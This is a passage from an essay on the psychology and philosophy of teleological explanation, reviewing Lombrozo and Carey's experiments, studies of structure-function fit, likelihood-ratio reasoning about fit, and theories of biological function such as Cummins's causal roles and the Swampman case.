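Experiment 4 is the most direct evidence for the generality condition, but it is fragile. If one of the 36 people who read three stories had said no instead of yes, the result would have missed the usual threshold for significance. The extra stories also raised acceptance of the mechanistic answer, from 75% to 97%, almost exactly as much as they raised acceptance of the explanation by purpose. Lombrozo and Carey point out that repetition made all the causes in the story look more regular. That is a fair reply if generality matters for every kind of explanation, but then the experiment doesn't show anything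 specific to explanations by purpose. The 75% is also surprisingly low, because 92% had accepted the mechanistic answer for popularity stories in Experiment 1. The group that read a single story may simply have been less willing to accept explanations of any kind.

An earlier conference paper, Lombrozo and Carey's *Teleological Explanation* (2003), reported a larger effect. Two similar stories raised acceptance from 50% to 91%, with 24 people reading the longer version. But the paper presented conditions from the same research project, so it isn't an independent replication.

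Experiment 5 tested whether generality could explain why people disagree about a single popularity story. Those who accept the purpose answer might be the ones who find the sequence of events normal. After judging one story, 36 Harvard students rated the plausibility of a second story about the same person. In one example, the first story is about Carl, who sells glow-in-the-dark hats to joggers without knowing why they like bright ones. In the second, he notices that introductory yoga books sell well and orders more, without knowing that joggers are buying them to learn stretches. Students who had accepted the purpose answer for the first story rated the second 6.2 out of 7 for plausibility on average, compared with 5.5 among those who had rejected it.

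Only ten students rejected the purpose answer. Lombrozo and Carey used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test would not have reached significance. Students also judged the explanation before they rated the second story, so accepting the explanation may have made the story seem more plausible, rather than the reverse. However, the ratings had no such relationship with the other answers, and among students who accepted the purpose answer, those who found it more satisfying also tended to find the second story more plausible.

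Lombrozo and Carey conclude that adults accept an explanation by purpose when the function helped bring the thing about and did so through a process that fits a predictable pattern. The first condition has much better support. The second, generality, is a reasonable explanation of all the results, but each experiment that favours it has at least one plausible alternative explanation.

### Explanation for Export

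Lombrozo and Carey think people care about these two things in particular because explanations pick out information for later predictions and interventions. They call this proposal Explanation for Export, a name Godfrey-Smith suggested, because we can carry a good explanation over to new cases.

To change something, we need to know its causes. If an effect played no part in producing a feature, knowing about the effect won't help us produce or prevent similar features, which is why people reject purposes in the accident stories. But everything that happens has more causes than we could mention. A forest fire started by an unattended campfire also needed oxygen. Oxygen is present whether or not a forest burns, so mentioning it doesn't help anyone predict the next fire. People cite the campfire because campfires are present in only some forests and make a difference often enough to be worth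 watching for.

On this view, a function is worth citing when it helps people predict other cases. A reader who has read one story about Fred has little reason to think that usefulness will shape the next product he sells. After three stories, the reader can predict that Fred's gophers will end up with whatever helps them destroy weeds, even though Fred understands none of it.

The proposal also helps explain why explanations by purpose seem to belong to certain kinds of things. Artefacts and living things each have a standard process, design or natural selection, through which functions regularly help bring things about. Rocks have no such process. Even if a rock had its shape because of what the shape does, people might hesitate to say so, because they know of no pattern that the case fits.

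Generality is a different requirement from selection, though the two may seem alike. Philosophers added selection to Wright's formula to exclude one-off cases like the broken gas hose. Fred's story already contains a kind of selection, since some gophers had pointy claws, customers preferred those gophers because of what the claws did, and Fred made more of them. A philosopher who counts customers' choices as selection could say that damaging roots is a function of the claws. Yet roughly half the readers of a single story wouldn't explain the claws by that function.

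Lombrozo and Carey remark that, if they are right, they will have given a teleological explanation of explanation. By their own first condition, this requires that people explain things as they do *because* doing so has helped them to predict and intervene, either over the course of evolution or in each person's experience. The five experiments don't show this, because they tested which explanations people accept, not where the habit of explaining came from. They can support the more modest claim that people prefer explanations with features that ought to make them useful.

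### What people infer from an explanation

If explanations give people information they can apply to new cases, then people who explain the same fact differently should draw different conclusions from it. Several later experiments have found this, although the effects tend to be small.

Lombrozo (2009), in *Explanation and categorization*, told 96 Berkeley students about invented animals, plants and artefacts. One was a flower called a holing. A substance in its stem, brom, makes it bend over, which lets its pollen rub off on field mice. The students explained why holings bend over and then rated how likely two new flowers were to be holings, one with brom that didn't bend and one without brom that did. Earlier research had found that people usually give causes more weight than effects when categorising things. Students who cited only the cause did the same, and on average they rated the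 item with the cause as 14 percentage points more likely to belong to the category than the item with the effect. Students who mentioned the function rated the item with the cause as 15 points less likely to belong.

The students had chosen their own explanations, so the explanations may not have been responsible for the difference. In a second experiment, with 192 students, Lombrozo didn't mention a function and asked half of them what purpose the feature might serve. Of the students who weren't asked, 71% chose the item with the cause, compared with 55% of those who were. In the probability ratings, the advantage of the cause was 15 points without the question and minus 1 with it. Thinking about a purpose therefore removed the preference for causes, but it didn't produce the preference for effects that had seemed to appear in the first experiment. Most of the change came from the artefacts,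 though the difference between artefacts and natural things wasn't statistically reliable.

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, review a study of an invented plant called a narp. A gene gives narps their speckles, and the speckles attract butterflies that pollinate them. Participants learned both facts and then explained in a sentence why narps have speckles. They also learned another fact about narps, such as that their speckles are high in contrast, and judged whether it would be true of two other speckled plants, one that shared only the gene and one that shared only the function.

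Among 252 people who did this task with various plants, animals and artefacts, those who gave a functional explanation expected more similarity between things with the same function, by about 0.9 points on a nine-point scale. Those who gave a mechanistic explanation did not reliably expect more similarity between things with the same cause. When experimenters supplied the explanation to another 484 people, the functional one again led to higher ratings for things that shared a function, but the difference was smaller (6.07 versus 5.69). Because all the participants knew the same causal facts, these results are a good test of whether the explanation itself matters, and it seems to have a small effect, at least for functions.

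Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld also describe an experiment on what people are willing to call a cause. A type of shrimp eats three foods. The first makes the shrimp reflect ultraviolet light, the second would prevent this, and the third blocks the effect of the second. The third food matters only because it removes an obstacle, and people tend to be reluctant to call such a thing a cause. Participants were less reluctant when they learned that reflecting the light helps the shrimp regulate its temperature and that the shrimp evolved to eat the first and third foods for this reason. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld suggest that people who think in terms of functions care less about the exact mechanism. This makes sense if they are looking for relationships they can rely on, because an animal that has evolved to produce an effect may well keep producing it when some details change.

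The result most relevant to the central claim of Explanation for Export comes from a 2017 study by Nadya Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo. According to the review, people rated mechanistic explanations higher when they expected to make inferences from mechanisms, and functional explanations higher when they expected to make them from functions. We would expect this if people judge explanations partly by their future use. But holings and narps don't exist, so we can't learn from experiments with them whether people who reason from functions make better predictions.

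### Why it is there and what it is for

A much larger study supports the claim that causal history matters, but also shows that some talk of purpose doesn't depend on history. Joo, Yousif and Knobe, in *Teleology beyond explanation*, described artefacts that a town had begun to use for something new. For example, some metal tubes were made as drinking straws, but the townspeople all agreed to use them only as wind chimes. The study had 800 participants, and the researchers preregistered their methods and analyses. Some participants judged whether the tubes are the way they are *so that* they can make music in the wind, and others judged whether the tubes are *for* making music in the wind. Others answered the same questions about the original purpose.

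On a scale from 0 to 7, people rated the original purpose at 4.92 as an explanation of the object's features and the new purpose at 3.09. When asked what the object is for, they rated the new purpose higher, at 4.36 compared with 3.88 for the original. In further experiments, people were more willing to say that an object was for its new purpose if everyone used it that way, if everyone agreed that it should be used that way, and if it worked well, even though none of these things can change why someone gave the tubes their shape.

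Every object in the study had a designer, so the results don't show whether people would accept a consequence etiology without design. The average of 3.09 for the new purpose is also surprisingly high. It is only slightly below the midpoint of 3.5, even though nobody had thought of that purpose when the objects were made. As in the accident stories, some people seem not to apply the causal requirement, or not to apply it strictly.

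The distinction affects how we should read other evidence that people think in terms of purposes. Tugby, in *Teleology*, cites recent research suggesting that ordinary intuitions about the world are "thoroughly teleological". That could be true of what people think things are for without being true of how they explain them. ojalehto, Waxman and Medin raise a similar doubt in *Teleological reasoning about nature*. As Joo and colleagues summarise their view, someone can say that trees are for providing oxygen to express how trees relate to other living things, without any belief about how trees came to exist.

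### Acceptance and warrant

People's acceptance of an explanation by purpose doesn't show that it is warranted, partly because they can apply a sensible requirement to false beliefs about history. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld report that adults are more likely to agree that water condenses in order to moisten the air if they believe in something like Gaia, a force that looks after the Earth. If such a force existed and made water condense for that reason, the explanation would be good. Aristotle may have made the same kind of mistake when he explained why rocks fall. He was wrong about physics, but he needn't have had a different idea of what an explanation by purpose requires.

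People also accept explanations that they would reject on reflection. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The human function compunction*, looked for a hidden bias towards purposes in adults. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, report that this and later research found that adults accept more unwarranted explanations by purpose when they have to answer quickly, and that even professional physical scientists make this kind of error. Liquin and Lombrozo think that people often rely on how well a thing's form suits its supposed function, which is easier to judge than its history.

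Children can learn from examples to explain things by purpose. In *Young children's learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations*, Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise gave four- and five-year-olds explanations of five non-living natural objects, by purpose for some children and mechanistic for others. The children could then extend the kind they had heard to new objects, and they learned both kinds equally well. An explanation can therefore come to seem natural because other people explain things that way, whatever the thing's history.

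For the same reason, a survey couldn't settle whether a chatbot apologises in order to please people, however many respondents agreed that it does.

Rejecting an explanation doesn't show that it is unwarranted either. About half the readers of a single popularity story rejected the purpose explanation, and most of those Lombrozo and Carey asked agreed that the function had made the difference. Whether they were wrong to reject it depends on whether an explanation of this kind must fit a general pattern to be correct. It doesn't seem to. Sally's caves are large partly because large caves echo, and that would still be true if no park owner ever did such a thing again. A pattern makes the fact more useful to know, so the readers who rejected the explanation may have been judging how useful it was to them rather than whether it was true.

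## Does a good fit between form and function persuade people on its own?

Lombrozo and Carey told readers of the cave stories how the caves came to be large. Outside an experiment, people rarely know how a thing came to have its form. Few people who explain a bird's wings by flight could describe how wings evolved, but anyone can see that wings are a good shape for flying. Liquin and Lombrozo propose that people judge explanations by purpose largely by structure-function fit, meaning how well a thing's form suits its supposed function.

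Their example is the aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar with a long, skinny middle finger. Biologists say it has this finger for pulling grubs out of logs. According to a legend of the Sakalava people, it uses the finger to cut a vein in sleeping humans. The finger looks well suited to either job, so both explanations have some appeal, but only the one about grubs fits the finger's history.

Liquin and Lombrozo regard a good fit only as a clue that an explanation is correct, one that better information can override. Earthworms' tunnels air the soil very well, but someone who knows that earthworms tunnel to find food and avoid the sun will reject airing the soil as the reason. Conversely, someone who knows how the peacock's display spread will accept mating as the reason a peacock fans its feathers, even though the fanned feathers don't look especially suited to it.

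If people judge purpose by history, they should reject a purpose for a well-suited feature that arose by accident and accept one for a poorly suited feature that selection favoured. If they judge by fit alone, they should accept the first and reject the second. If they use fit as a clue to history, they should judge by fit at first, then change their minds when they learn the history.

### Naming a function

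Liquin and Lombrozo ran five experiments with a total of 852 American adults recruited online. The first four used invented animals, such as yugrens, which have large paws, and tellops, which have thick fur.

In Experiment 1, each of 201 people read one explanation of one feature and rated how satisfying it was from 1 to 7. All the explanations cited natural selection. The shortest contained little else, while longer ones added that yugrens had once varied in paw size and that those with larger paws had reproduced more successfully. Some explanations also named a function of large paws, which was better balance on rocky ground. People found more detailed explanations more satisfying when no function was named, but the amount of detail made no reliable difference when one was. Average ratings for explanations that named a function were close to 6, however, which left little room for detail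 to raise them.

Experiment 2 avoided this problem. In it, 178 people compared a more detailed explanation with a less detailed one, on a scale from −3 to 3 where positive numbers favoured detail. Naming a function in both explanations lowered the preference for detail by 1.80 points. An extra sentence about gradual change in the population had no reliable effect, so the drop didn't come just from adding text. Saying only that thick fur "serves an important function" lowered the preference by 1.09 points, about 60% of the full effect, even though these readers had no named function to compare with the fur.

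Mentioning a function reduced people's preference for detail from 0.92 to 0.02 even when Liquin and Lombrozo replaced the evolutionary details with details about genes and proteins, which a function doesn't imply. This suggests that the preference doesn't fall only because a function makes people take natural selection for granted.

Ignoring the details is often reasonable. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: someone who recognises an alarm clock can predict that pressing certain buttons will produce a loud noise hours later, without knowing anything about the electronics. But the results don't show that people ignore history. In both main experiments, the researchers told people to assume that natural selection had produced the feature, and every explanation included this claim. The researchers varied how much people learned about the history, but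 it was always a history of the right kind.

### Ratings of fit

In Experiment 3, 161 people made similar comparisons, but some of the functions suited their features badly. In one explanation, large paws helped yugrens detect nearby predators, and in another, thick fur helped tellops spot prey in dim light. People who had read about functions then rated how well each feature fitted its function. The better the fit in one explanation compared with the other, the more they tended to prefer it, and these differences in fit accounted for 23% of the variation in their preferences. Fit predicted preferences better than ratings of how good the feature or the function was, or of how much the function mattered for survival, reproduction or attracting mates. Its advantage over the goodness of the feature was the least certain, appearing in only 66% of random resamples of the data.

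This experiment comes closest to testing how people judge a poorly suited feature that selection favoured. Participants read that yugrens had evolved large paws because these helped them detect predators, and they still found such explanations less satisfying when the feature fit its function poorly. We would expect this if fit matters to people in its own right. But participants may have doubted such an unlikely history despite being told to assume it, and they rated how satisfying the explanation was, not whether it was correct.

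Experiment 4 repeated the procedure with 141 people and meaningless features, such as "dorastic mintels". Nobody can tell how well dorastic mintels suit camouflage, but people's ratings of fit still accounted for 11% of the variation in their preferences. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that each person imagined what the feature was. When they shuffled the ratings among people who had judged the same feature and function, the link between fit and preference disappeared, whereas it had remained after the same shuffling in Experiment 3. This supports their suggestion, but we would also expect it if people who liked an explanation for some other reason then rated its fit as good.

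### Fit and false explanations

Experiment 5 tested whether fit leads people to accept explanations that are wrong. The 171 participants judged 100 one-sentence explanations as true or false. Thirty of these gave a purpose without scientific warrant, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". About half the participants had roughly four seconds for each sentence, and the rest had no time limit. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how well each of the thirty phenomena fitted its supposed function.

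People accepted 52% of the unwarranted explanations, and fit strongly predicted which ones. Each point of fit multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6 under time pressure and by about 2.1 without it. For example, one more point would raise an even chance of acceptance to about 62% under time pressure and 67% without it.

Surprisingly, fit was a stronger predictor among people who had time to think. We would expect the reverse if fit gave people a quick first impression that their knowledge of history later corrected. Liquin and Lombrozo point out that hurried answers may just be noisier, or that judging fit may take effort. Time pressure also reduced accuracy on the other 70 sentences about as much, so this experiment provides no evidence that haste makes people especially prone to seeing purposes.

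People rated fit after judging the explanations, so their judgements could have influenced their ratings. Liquin and Lombrozo reply that the question about fit didn't mention which thing was supposed to explain the other. People gave particle collisions a fit of 5.97 with producing chemical reactions, although the collisions cause the reactions and not the other way round. This reply is weak, because many participants may have believed the explanation about particles. Their better reply is that time pressure changed how many explanations people accepted but had no effect on their later ratings of fit.

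The same experiment also provides some evidence that history matters. People accepted more of the unwarranted explanations if they agreed that nature is a powerful being or that God designed the traits of living things, as was the case with belief in a force like Gaia.

### When people know the history

In the cave stories and others like them, the fit was the same in every version, but most people rejected the purpose as an explanation when the feature had arisen by accident. Joo and colleagues also kept fit the same, by choosing objects that someone could easily have made for either of two purposes. For half the participants, the metal tubes began as straws and became wind chimes, and for the other half the order was reversed. Fit therefore can't explain why people preferred to explain the tubes' features by their original purpose. These results are strong evidence against the view that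 people judge by fit alone.

Joo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which good fit arose by accident. In one of their stories, five chemicals get into a batch of charcoal crayons by mistake. These chemicals make things turn bright yellow when burned, which is what some people preparing a fireworks display need. The 800 participants rated how far such objects were *for* the new job. They gave higher ratings if the object did the job well (3.19 against 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 7), but having the right ingredients for the job made no reliable difference. However, participants judged what the object was for, not why it was the way it was. The fit was also chemical, and so much harder to appreciate than the shape of a wing.

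Fit isn't enough to settle what people think a thing is for, either. Korman and Khemlani (2020), in *Teleological generics*, asked people to rate general statements from −3 (definitely false) to 3 (definitely true). "Eyes are for seeing" scored 2.88 and "eyes are for blinking" only 0.32, although another group had rated eyes a good fit for blinking (5.76 out of 7). Across 44 statements, fit helped predict which ones people accepted, but not reliably once the researchers added ratings of sentences such as "eyes, by virtue of being eyes, are for seeing" to the analysis. They conclude that people mentally represent a special connection between a kind of thing and its primary function.

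Korman and Khemlani found that causal history didn't explain people's judgements either, but they measured history poorly. They asked whether, for example, driving is a consequence of cars, which leaves out the historical part of Wright's formula. The sentences that best predicted people's judgements were also almost the same as the sentences being judged, so their predictive success isn't very informative.

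*Assessing the Causal Structure of Function* (Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman, 2004) combines physical structure and the maker's intention in one causal model. An object's structure and what someone does with it are the immediate causes of the function people see in it, while its design history and the user's goal are more distant causes. In this model, the maker's plans tell someone who can examine a hammer and watch it drive nails little more about what it can do. The plans matter much more to someone who asks why the hammer has a flat end, because today's hammering can't have given it that shape.

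None of these experiments varied both fit and history and then asked people to judge an explanation. Together, they suggest that people use fit as a clue when they don't know the history, and that most people rely on the history when they know it. Fit may still affect how satisfying they find an explanation whose history they accept.

### When fit is good evidence

How strongly a good fit suggests that the function helped produce the feature depends on how likely we would be to see such a fit if the function had helped, and how likely we would be to see it otherwise. Statisticians call the first probability divided by the second a likelihood ratio.

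Suppose a biologist learns that aye-ayes eat grubs from inside logs. Before examining the animal's hand, she asks whether selection shaped its middle finger for this work, and she gives the idea a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She then finds that the finger suits the job extremely well. Let us say that a fit this good would occur 60% of the time if selection had shaped the finger for grubs and 1% of the time if it hadn't. (These numbers are invented.) Then

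likelihood ratio = 0.60 / 0.01 = 60,

new odds = 1/4 × 60 = 15 to 1.

Her estimate should rise from 20% to about 94%. If the finger had suited the job badly, the ratio would have been 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4, and her estimate would have fallen only to about 9%. With these numbers, a good fit is much stronger evidence for selection than a poor fit is against it.

Now suppose a visitor who knows nothing about aye-ayes sees the finger, thinks of 50 things it might be for, and picks the one it suits best. If selection shaped the finger for none of them, and each has an independent 1% chance of fitting this well, the probability that at least one does is

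1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.40.

If selection did shape the finger for one of the 50, the probability of finding at least one good fit is

1 − 0.40 × 0.99^49 ≈ 0.76.

The visitor may see the same finger and the same fit as the biologist, but because he chose the function after seeing the form, the likelihood ratio is now only about 1.9. If he starts with a 20% chance that selection shaped the finger for something on the list, he should end with about 32%. The chance that he has picked the right function is even lower.

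The biologist's evidence was strong mainly because of the 1%. A good fit is strong evidence when it would be very unlikely without the function's help. An eye needs many parts in the right arrangement, and few other arrangements would let an animal see. A smooth pebble suits dozens of uses, so its fit to any one of them is weak evidence. Heavy food use can also make a feature less likely to be found without selection, because such a feature will tend to disappear unless it brings some benefit. But this only suggests that there was a benefit and doesn't identify it.

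A fit can also be too good to be chance and still be misleading. Noses suit glasses well because opticians design glasses to sit on noses. We would see the same fit whether or not glasses had anything to do with why people have noses, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The Middle Eastern fruit flies are a subtler case, because only a comparison with flies around Puerto Rico showed that their convenient size was a by-product.

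People may give too little weight to how plausible a purpose was to begin with. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva, in *Causal Explanation*, review evidence that people treat how well a hypothesis explains something as a guide to how probable it is. In one study, by Douven and Schupbach, people watched ten balls come out of one of two urns, which a coin flip had selected. One urn held 30 black balls and 10 white, and the other 15 black and 25 white, so a black first ball was twice as likely to come from the first urn. After each draw, people rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and estimated its probability. Their estimates depended partly on how good they found the explanation, and not just on the correct probabilities. The measure of explanatory power that best predicted the estimates was

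log [P(data given the hypothesis) / P(data)],

which does not directly include how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. In this study the coin made the two urns equally probable, so leaving this out did no harm. With purposes it could do a great deal. If trees did produce oxygen so that animals could breathe, the oxygen would be no surprise, but the idea is very improbable to begin with, because trees release oxygen as a by-product of making their food.

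### Units and habits that look made for a purpose

A unit in a neural network that responds strongly to pictures of dogs can look as if it is there to detect dogs. How much this tells us depends on how someone found the unit. If a researcher searched thousands of units, looked at the pictures that activated one of them most and then thought of a description, she had many units and many possible functions to choose from, so the fit could be a coincidence. She can improve her evidence by predicting how the unit will respond to new pictures. If she is right, the fit is probably real, but she needs a different kind of test to learn whether detecting dogs explains why training left the unit as it is. Engineers usually fix the number of units before training begins, so a useless unit can stay in the network, whereas a useless organ uses energy that an animal must get from food.

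A chatbot's courteous apology is too well suited to pleasing people for the fit to be chance, but the fit may exist only because people wrote the letters of apology in its training text to please their readers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of apologising courteously if training rewarded answers that pleased people, and an 85% chance if it only learned to predict such letters. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so seeing a courteous apology barely helps us decide which kind of training produced it.

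## Can something have a function without a history of selection?

If two kinds of training can produce the same apology, one can reasonably ask whether a thing's history matters to its function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) point out in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* that when biologists name a trait's function, they usually mean what the trait contributes now. Several philosophers have tried to define functions without mentioning a history of selection.

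### What a part contributes

The best-known of these theories comes from *Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975). Cummins thought that scientists name a part's function to explain what the whole system can do, whereas earlier philosophers, including Hempel, had assumed that they do so to explain why the part is there. For example, each worker on an assembly line can do many things, but the worker's function is whichever of these we have to mention to explain how the line makes its product.

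Stated roughly, doing F is a part's function in a system, relative to an analysis of how the system manages to do G, if

- the part is able to do F in that system, and
- the analysis correctly explains how the system does G, partly by citing the part's ability to do F.

A causal-role function is an ability of a part that helps explain an ability of the whole system. The heart's ability to pump helps explain how the circulatory system can carry food, oxygen and waste around the body, so pumping is a function of the heart relative to that analysis. But the heart's beating also explains how the circulatory system can make a throbbing noise at various speeds. Cummins doesn't rule out this second analysis absolutely, because he thinks the worth of an analysis is a matter of degree. An analysis is worth more the more the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole system's, differ from it in kind,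 and need complicated organisation to produce the result. An analysis of a noise into smaller noises meets all three criteria poorly, so calling the heart a noise-maker is "comparatively strained and pointless".

Many critics think the theory still lets in too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. Cummins can answer that the pipe is too simple for the analysis to be interesting. That answer is harder to give to *Functional Analysis and Etiology* (McClamrock 1993), which describes the heart as a slow-burning fuse that eventually kills its owner by a heart attack. Killing people isn't what hearts are for, but the body's capacity to have heart attacks is complicated, and a good analysis of it would cite the simpler abilities of many parts.

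Malfunction is also a problem for causal-role accounts. On these accounts, a part has the function of doing F only if it can do F, so a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping, and its failure to pump isn't a malfunction. Brandon Conley's proposed solution, described in *Rethinking Biological Functions* (Dong and Piccinini 2024), is that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. This works for one diseased heart among many healthy ones, but it depends on which systems we count as similar.

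### Can a causal role explain why the part is there?

Cummins denied that a function could ever explain the presence of a natural thing. If someone asks why a sundial has an upright pointer, "because it casts a shadow on the dial" is a good answer, since it gives the maker's reason. Suppose instead that the pointer is a piece of a ruined building that fell onto a mosaic. Even if local people have told the time by it for centuries, its shadow doesn't explain how it got there.

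Cummins thought natural selection made no difference to this. A mutation changes an animal's genetic plan regardless of what the new part will do. Selection can then remove the animals with bad plans, but it can't alter a plan. He concluded that selection explains why there are animals of a certain kind, not why those animals have the part.

McClamrock gives the selected-effects theorist's answer, that the pumping of earlier hearts helped determine which genetic plans survived. This seems right, at least as an explanation of why hearts as a type still exist.

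McClamrock also thinks the causal-role theory needs a historical condition of its own. A part has the function F only if its doing F helps explain why it can now do F. This excludes the fuse, because hearts didn't become the way they are by killing their owners. Cummins had argued that biologists can identify functions without considering evolution, since we would still say that pigeons' wings are for flying even if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive. McClamrock points out that this example shows only that *present* usefulness isn't required. Flying helped pigeons in the past, and that could be why we still call it the function.

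The causal-role theory needs some way to count pumping as a function of the heart without also counting the heart's role in heart attacks, but it could use something other than a history of selection. An obvious alternative is benefit to the animal, since pumping is good for it and heart attacks are not.

### Usefulness without a past

Bigelow and Pargetter take this approach in *Functions* (1987), comparing functions to biological fitness. Biologists treat fitness as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that may never break. They do so because if fitness meant the number of offspring an animal actually had, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition. Identical twins in the same environment are equally fit, even if one dies in an accident before breeding.

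Bigelow and Pargetter say that a trait has a function if it gives the creature a disposition that improves its chances of survival in its natural habitat. On their view, a useful mutation has a function from the start, and we can say that the trait later spread because it had a function. They think this explanation would be circular on the selected-effects theory.

They raise a difficulty themselves. Heart sounds help doctors save patients, so the theory implies that the sounds have the function of alerting doctors. They agree that this seems wrong. They suggest that the sounds are an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not they helped anyone, and that perhaps the theory should exclude such cases. But excluding an effect because the trait would be there without it comes very close to adopting Wright's condition that the trait is there because of what it does.

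In *Function, Fitness and Disposition*, Mitchell objects that the theory addresses a different question from Wright's. In many primate species, males are larger than females. Darwin thought that size helped males fight over mates, while another biologist suggested that the size difference let the sexes eat different foods. If food were the reason, the difference should appear in monogamous species, where pairs feed together. Clutton-Brock and Harvey found it in polygamous species instead, which supports Darwin. A disposition to win fights explains why a large male leaves more offspring than a small one, but by itself it doesn't explain why most males are large today, which is what Clutton-Brock and Harvey were trying to find out.

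### Contributions to goals

Boorse's view that functions are contributions to the goals of goal-directed systems also requires no history of selection. Dong and Piccinini think that goal-direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for having functions, and that the view has trouble explaining malfunction. They propose instead that a trait's functions are its regular contributions to survival, development, reproduction or helping others. The word "regular" excludes flukes. If a headache sends someone out to buy painkillers just before a bomb destroys their office, headaches don't acquire the function of saving people from bombs.

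A supporter of this view can say that a new mutation has a function as soon as it lets a bacterium digest a new sugar. *Selection is Inescapable* (2024) replies that the selected-effects theory can deal with new mutations, because new traits usually arise as small changes to parts that already have a selection history. The paper accepts that a trait with no such history has no function yet.

They also describe a pandemic of pneumonia in which most people's lungs stop supplying oxygen to the blood. If a function is a regular contribution, lungs would lose theirs just when doctors most need to say that they are failing. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, answer that we should look at the occasions when lungs do contribute to survival, which they do by supplying oxygen. The same reasoning works for sperm. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but when one contributes to reproduction,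 it almost always does so by fertilising an egg. Dong and Piccinini suggest that a contribution is regular enough if natural selection could act on it.

Fabian Hundertmark, one of the critics, responded with a dilemma. If F can be a trait's function even when no trait of that type does F, as long as doing F would be useful enough for selection to favour it, then a womb has the function of releasing eggs, because a womb that released eggs would be useful. If some traits of the type must actually do F, the pandemic remains a problem, at least if it affects everyone. The obvious solution is to count what lungs did before the pandemic, but that makes function depend on history again.

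### Parts that keep each other going

According to Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), a part with a function must help maintain the organism's organisation, and that organisation must produce the part. A heart meets both conditions because it moves nutrients and oxygen around the body, and the body builds and repairs it. This account keeps much of Wright's idea. Within a single lifetime, a heart is still there partly because it pumps, since it would soon cease to exist if it stopped.

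Reproduction is the hard case. Some salmon die as a result of spawning, so their sex organs do nothing to maintain the fish that has them. Saborido and colleagues credit this kind of objection to Craig Delancey and reply that parent and offspring belong to the same continuing organisation. This allows the sex organs to have a function, but it makes it less clear where one self-maintaining system ends and another begins.

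Other philosophers argue that the way an organism regulates itself is already a form of selection. An *E. coli* bacterium can either swim straight or tumble and set off in a random direction. Proteins inside it respond to the concentration of food, so that it keeps swimming when the concentration rises and tumbles when it falls. This control system therefore prolongs movements that lead towards food and interrupts those that lead away. On this view, reaching food is the purpose of the movement, whatever the bacterium's ancestry. The movement still has a consequence etiology, but it covers seconds instead of generations. One awkward result is that the control system itself has no purpose unless something else regulates it.

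### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys Davidson's body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and writes what look like philosophy papers.

Davidson used the story to ask whether Swampman has thoughts, but it also poses a problem for historical theories of function. Swampman's heart pumps exactly as Davidson's did. But its resemblance to earlier hearts is a coincidence, so pumping isn't its function on the selected-effects theory. If Davidson had a diseased kidney, Swampman has one just like it, but the theory implies that Swampman's kidney isn't malfunctioning.

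Millikan accepts this verdict. Mitchell finds Millikan's comparison with fool's gold unsatisfying because it assumes that history is essential to functions, which the other side denies.

Bigelow and Pargetter instead propose a theory on which function doesn't depend on history. In their version of the story, a world just like ours came into existence by chance five minutes ago. Their theory gives functions to the teeth that chew and the hearts that pump in that world, and they find it very hard to believe that none of these has one.

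Mitchell doubts that intuitions about imaginary worlds should decide the matter, and offers a real pair of near-duplicates. Monarch butterflies taste bad, and their bright colours warn birds not to eat them. Viceroy butterflies look almost the same, but Mitchell describes them as good to eat, so their colours deceive birds. The wings look alike and have the same effect, but we say they have different functions because they evolved differently. (Feeding experiments have cast doubt on whether viceroys taste good, but other harmless mimics would make the same point.) The example is weaker than it looks, because the butterflies also differ in taste today, so someone who ignores history could also say that one pattern warns and the other deceives.

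Millikan's verdict seems right if the question is why Swampman has a heart. He has one because of a freak accident, not because hearts pump blood. The verdict is much harder to accept if the question is whether his kidney needs treatment. But theories of function that leave out history don't automatically get this right either. A kidney that can't filter has no causal-role function of filtering, and we can call it defective by comparison with other kidneys only if we group Swampman with human beings, even though he descends from none.

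### Newer objections to selected effects

García-Valdecasas and Deacon make four objections to the selected-effects theory. Two of them apply only to versions that allow any effect of an inherited trait to count as its function. Hearts are reliably red and reliably pump, and these versions can't explain why only pumping is a function of the heart. Neander's version can, because hearts were not selected *for* being red.

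Their other two objections apply to every version. They argue that natural selection is a passive filter that does no physical work. Organisms do the work of staying alive and producing a surplus of variants, only some of which survive. Selection therefore presupposes parts that already function, and a theory that explains each function by earlier selection leads to an endless regress. They propose to identify functions by the work an organism does, moment by moment, to counter its tendency to run down. For example, we can measure the metabolic work a mammal does to stay warm as it loses heat through its skin.

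The selected-effects theory was never meant to explain how blood gets pumped, so it is no objection that selection doesn't pump blood. The regress also depends on calling the first heart's pumping a function. A defender can say that early hearts had a useful effect, that selection favoured them because of it, and that only later hearts have pumping as their function. This may be an odd use of "function", but it isn't circular.

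Another difficulty is that selection comes in degrees, while function doesn't seem to. A slightly better eye can displace a good one, and García-Valdecasas and Deacon point out that the displaced eye wasn't useless. It would be strange to say that only the better eye had the function of seeing, or that an eye under weak selection has that function only to a small degree. It is also unclear how much selection a function requires. Justine Kingsbury describes beach rocks that the sea wears away at different rates. The hard ones last longer because they are hard, which resembles a very simple kind of selection, but nobody thinks their hardness has a function.

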